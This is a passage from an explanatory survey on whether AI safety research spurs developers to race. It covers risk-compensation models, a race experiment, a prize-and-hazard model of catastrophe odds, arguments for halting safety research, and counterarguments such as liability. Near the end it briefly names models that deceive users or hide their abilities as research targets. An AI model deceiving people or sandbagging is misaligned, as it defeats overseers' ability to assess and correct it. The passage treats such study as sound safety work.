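When safety research advances faster, AI firms give up less profit growth by pacing development to match it. Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race, with a yearly risk of 6 percent. If safety advances at half of racing speed, pacing lowers growth by 10 percentage points, so racing pays better. If safety advances at 80 percent of racing speed, pacing lowers growth by only 4 points, and both firms do better by pacing.

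Whether safety research encourages racing therefore depends on the type of research. Work that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety knowledge lowers λ and favours racing, while work that helps safety knowledge catch up raises g and favours pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that even if safety advances almost as fast as firms can race, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

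*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares more safety work with a common limit on speed. It models the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a rule chosen to serve their joint interests would extend it to 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance in the race only to 53.6 percent.

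The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the top of a range rather than an estimate. The comparison is more informative than the levels. In the model, safety audits under the White House Accord don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

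The researchers found no significant difference in unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 percent risk levels, although simple risk compensation predicts more at 60 percent. Players made more unsafe choices when their opponent had just made one, and also tended to do so when they fell behind. The difference from the 10 percent group was larger, but from the second round on, the risk level had no significant direct effect once the analysis included rivals' choices and positions in the race. The result suggests that competition may matter more than the level of danger, although players in a game have much less at stake than a company does.

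Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu, in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, find that subsidizing a safety-conscious developer can also lead its competitors to take more risk to catch up. They think subsidies that depend on passing a safety audit would probably work much better.

### How well the climate mechanisms fit AI

The rebound effect is a close analogy. A safety method makes each step in capability less dangerous, so a developer may take more steps, just as a driver may travel further when an efficient car makes each kilometre cheaper. Both responses can be measured with the same formula, with risk in place of energy. Neither response requires anyone to look ahead, and either can be worthwhile if whoever makes it pays for all the harm.

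Nobody has data on how much capability a developer adds when the risk falls. Estimates of rebound for cars or appliances can't substitute for that data, because they depend on how people respond to prices.

The green paradox applies poorly to AI developers because they have no fixed stock to sell. Releasing a model today doesn't stop a company from releasing another next year, whereas an oil owner can sell each barrel only once. Because the company earns no scarcity rent by waiting, the prospect of safer AI in ten years doesn't lower the value of anything it could hold back.

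The closest AI parallel to the green paradox is a company hurrying to finish a model before an expected rule takes effect. Such a rule creates this incentive if it treats existing models more leniently than new ones. For example, the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied in August 2025 only to new models, so a company could gain time by releasing one just before then. The state laws in California and New York place duties on developers, so releasing a model early does less to avoid them. Competition also gives companies a reason to hurry, so a release shortly before a deadline would not prove that the rule caused it. Records of the original release plans would be better evidence.

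Even then, regulation would be the cause, and safety research could contribute only indirectly, for instance by producing evidence that made strict rules look likely.

Expected regulation could also slow AI development before the rules take effect, as the disinvestment effect slows oil extraction. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a company that expects a limit on training large models has less reason to build one. Expected progress in safety could instead encourage investment by making investors more confident that they will be able to sell powerful models.

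AI development has a counterpart to leakage, since a developer that slows down may lose customers and investors to a less careful one. In Gan's calculations, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down somewhat, but much less than a common rule would require. This result depends on how the companies would share the commercial prize, so rivals might not slow down if it were shared differently.

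### Arguments for halting safety research

*The Case for Stopping AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety researchers should stop because AI systems currently fail in obvious and manageable ways, and fixing these failures leaves only those that people can't foresee. It adds that the research gives developers valuable work for free, which helps them build more capable systems. One commenter went further and claimed that nobody could keep the effects of an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-level abilities, safe for people. If so, safety research could only postpone a failure.

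The philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* argues that safety measures could make an eventual AI failure more harmful. It compares AI development to a climb that is bound to end in a fall. Better equipment lets the climber get higher first, which makes the fall worse. The argument assumes that AI will inevitably fail, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

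Without the assumption that failure is inevitable, the outcome depends on two numbers:

expected harm = chance of failure × harm if it happens

Suppose without safety research a weak system is certain to fail and does 10 units of harm. If the research leads to a system that would do 20 units of harm if it failed, the research backfires when the chance of failure is above 50 percent and helps when it is below. The paper considers three replies, including optimism about avoiding failure and efforts to limit the damage, and argues that each faces serious difficulties. But argument alone can't establish the chance of failure or the amount of harm.

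Another argument, from 2026, is that safety research without regulation could leave the most reckless company in the lead. When researchers show that more safeguards are necessary, cautious companies adopt them and slow down, while reckless companies ignore them, release sooner and attract more investment. Reckless companies also use their stronger models to improve the next ones, so their lead grows. The proposed remedy is far more lobbying, advocacy and policy work, ideally without cutting research budgets.

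This argument is almost the reverse of risk compensation. In this argument, safety research burdens the companies that use it, while in the 2024 post it helps developers. Each may be right about different kinds of safety work. A long series of tests delays a release, but the classifiers for Fable 5 helped Anthropic, a cautious company, compete by allowing it to sell a model it had been holding back.

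### Arguments for continuing it

None of these arguments includes an estimate of the effect's size. Developers could take only slightly more risk, as drivers of efficient cars usually drive only slightly more, or they could take enough to outweigh the safety gain. Christiano's guess about safety research is one of the few figures available, and it concerns the speed of AI progress rather than total risk.

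The case for halting safety research also assumes that developers will hold back unsafe systems. If they would release them anyway, because they fear falling behind or don't believe the warnings, stopping the research only removes the protection it provides. Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot suggests that some companies would release unsafe systems.

Some safety work also does little to help sell a product. Researchers can test whether a model can deceive its users, study why training goes wrong, or find ways to detect a model that is hiding its abilities. They can also improve systems that companies are certain to release, since companies then have less room to respond by releasing more. A test may still encourage a company to release a model if it finds no danger, but it can also stop the release if it finds some, unlike a method that only makes models more helpful.

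Safety research can also provide evidence for regulation. The Amazon researchers' findings about Fable 5, for example, provided evidence for the June export controls. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace AI development. Without such tools, officials would find it harder to enforce a limit.

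A slowdown is also worth more if safety researchers use the time. In Gan's model, a year of safety work at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If researchers learned nothing, slowing down would only keep people exposed to each dangerous system for longer. People who want a pause therefore have a reason to support continued safety research during it.

Finally, developers would bear part of the loss from a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay for harm they cause. Suppose that, in the first version of the numerical illustration, the law makes the developer bear a loss of 50 instead of 10. The risk it chooses then falls from 0.8 percent to about 0.03 percent, and halving k still doubles the risk, but only to about 0.06 percent. If 50 is the full loss to everyone,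 the developer adds capability only where the benefit is worth the added danger.

Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, and after a catastrophe that killed most people, no court could make it pay. Gan assumes that in a race between three equal companies, each considers only a third of the danger it creates for the three companies, and none of the losses to everyone else.
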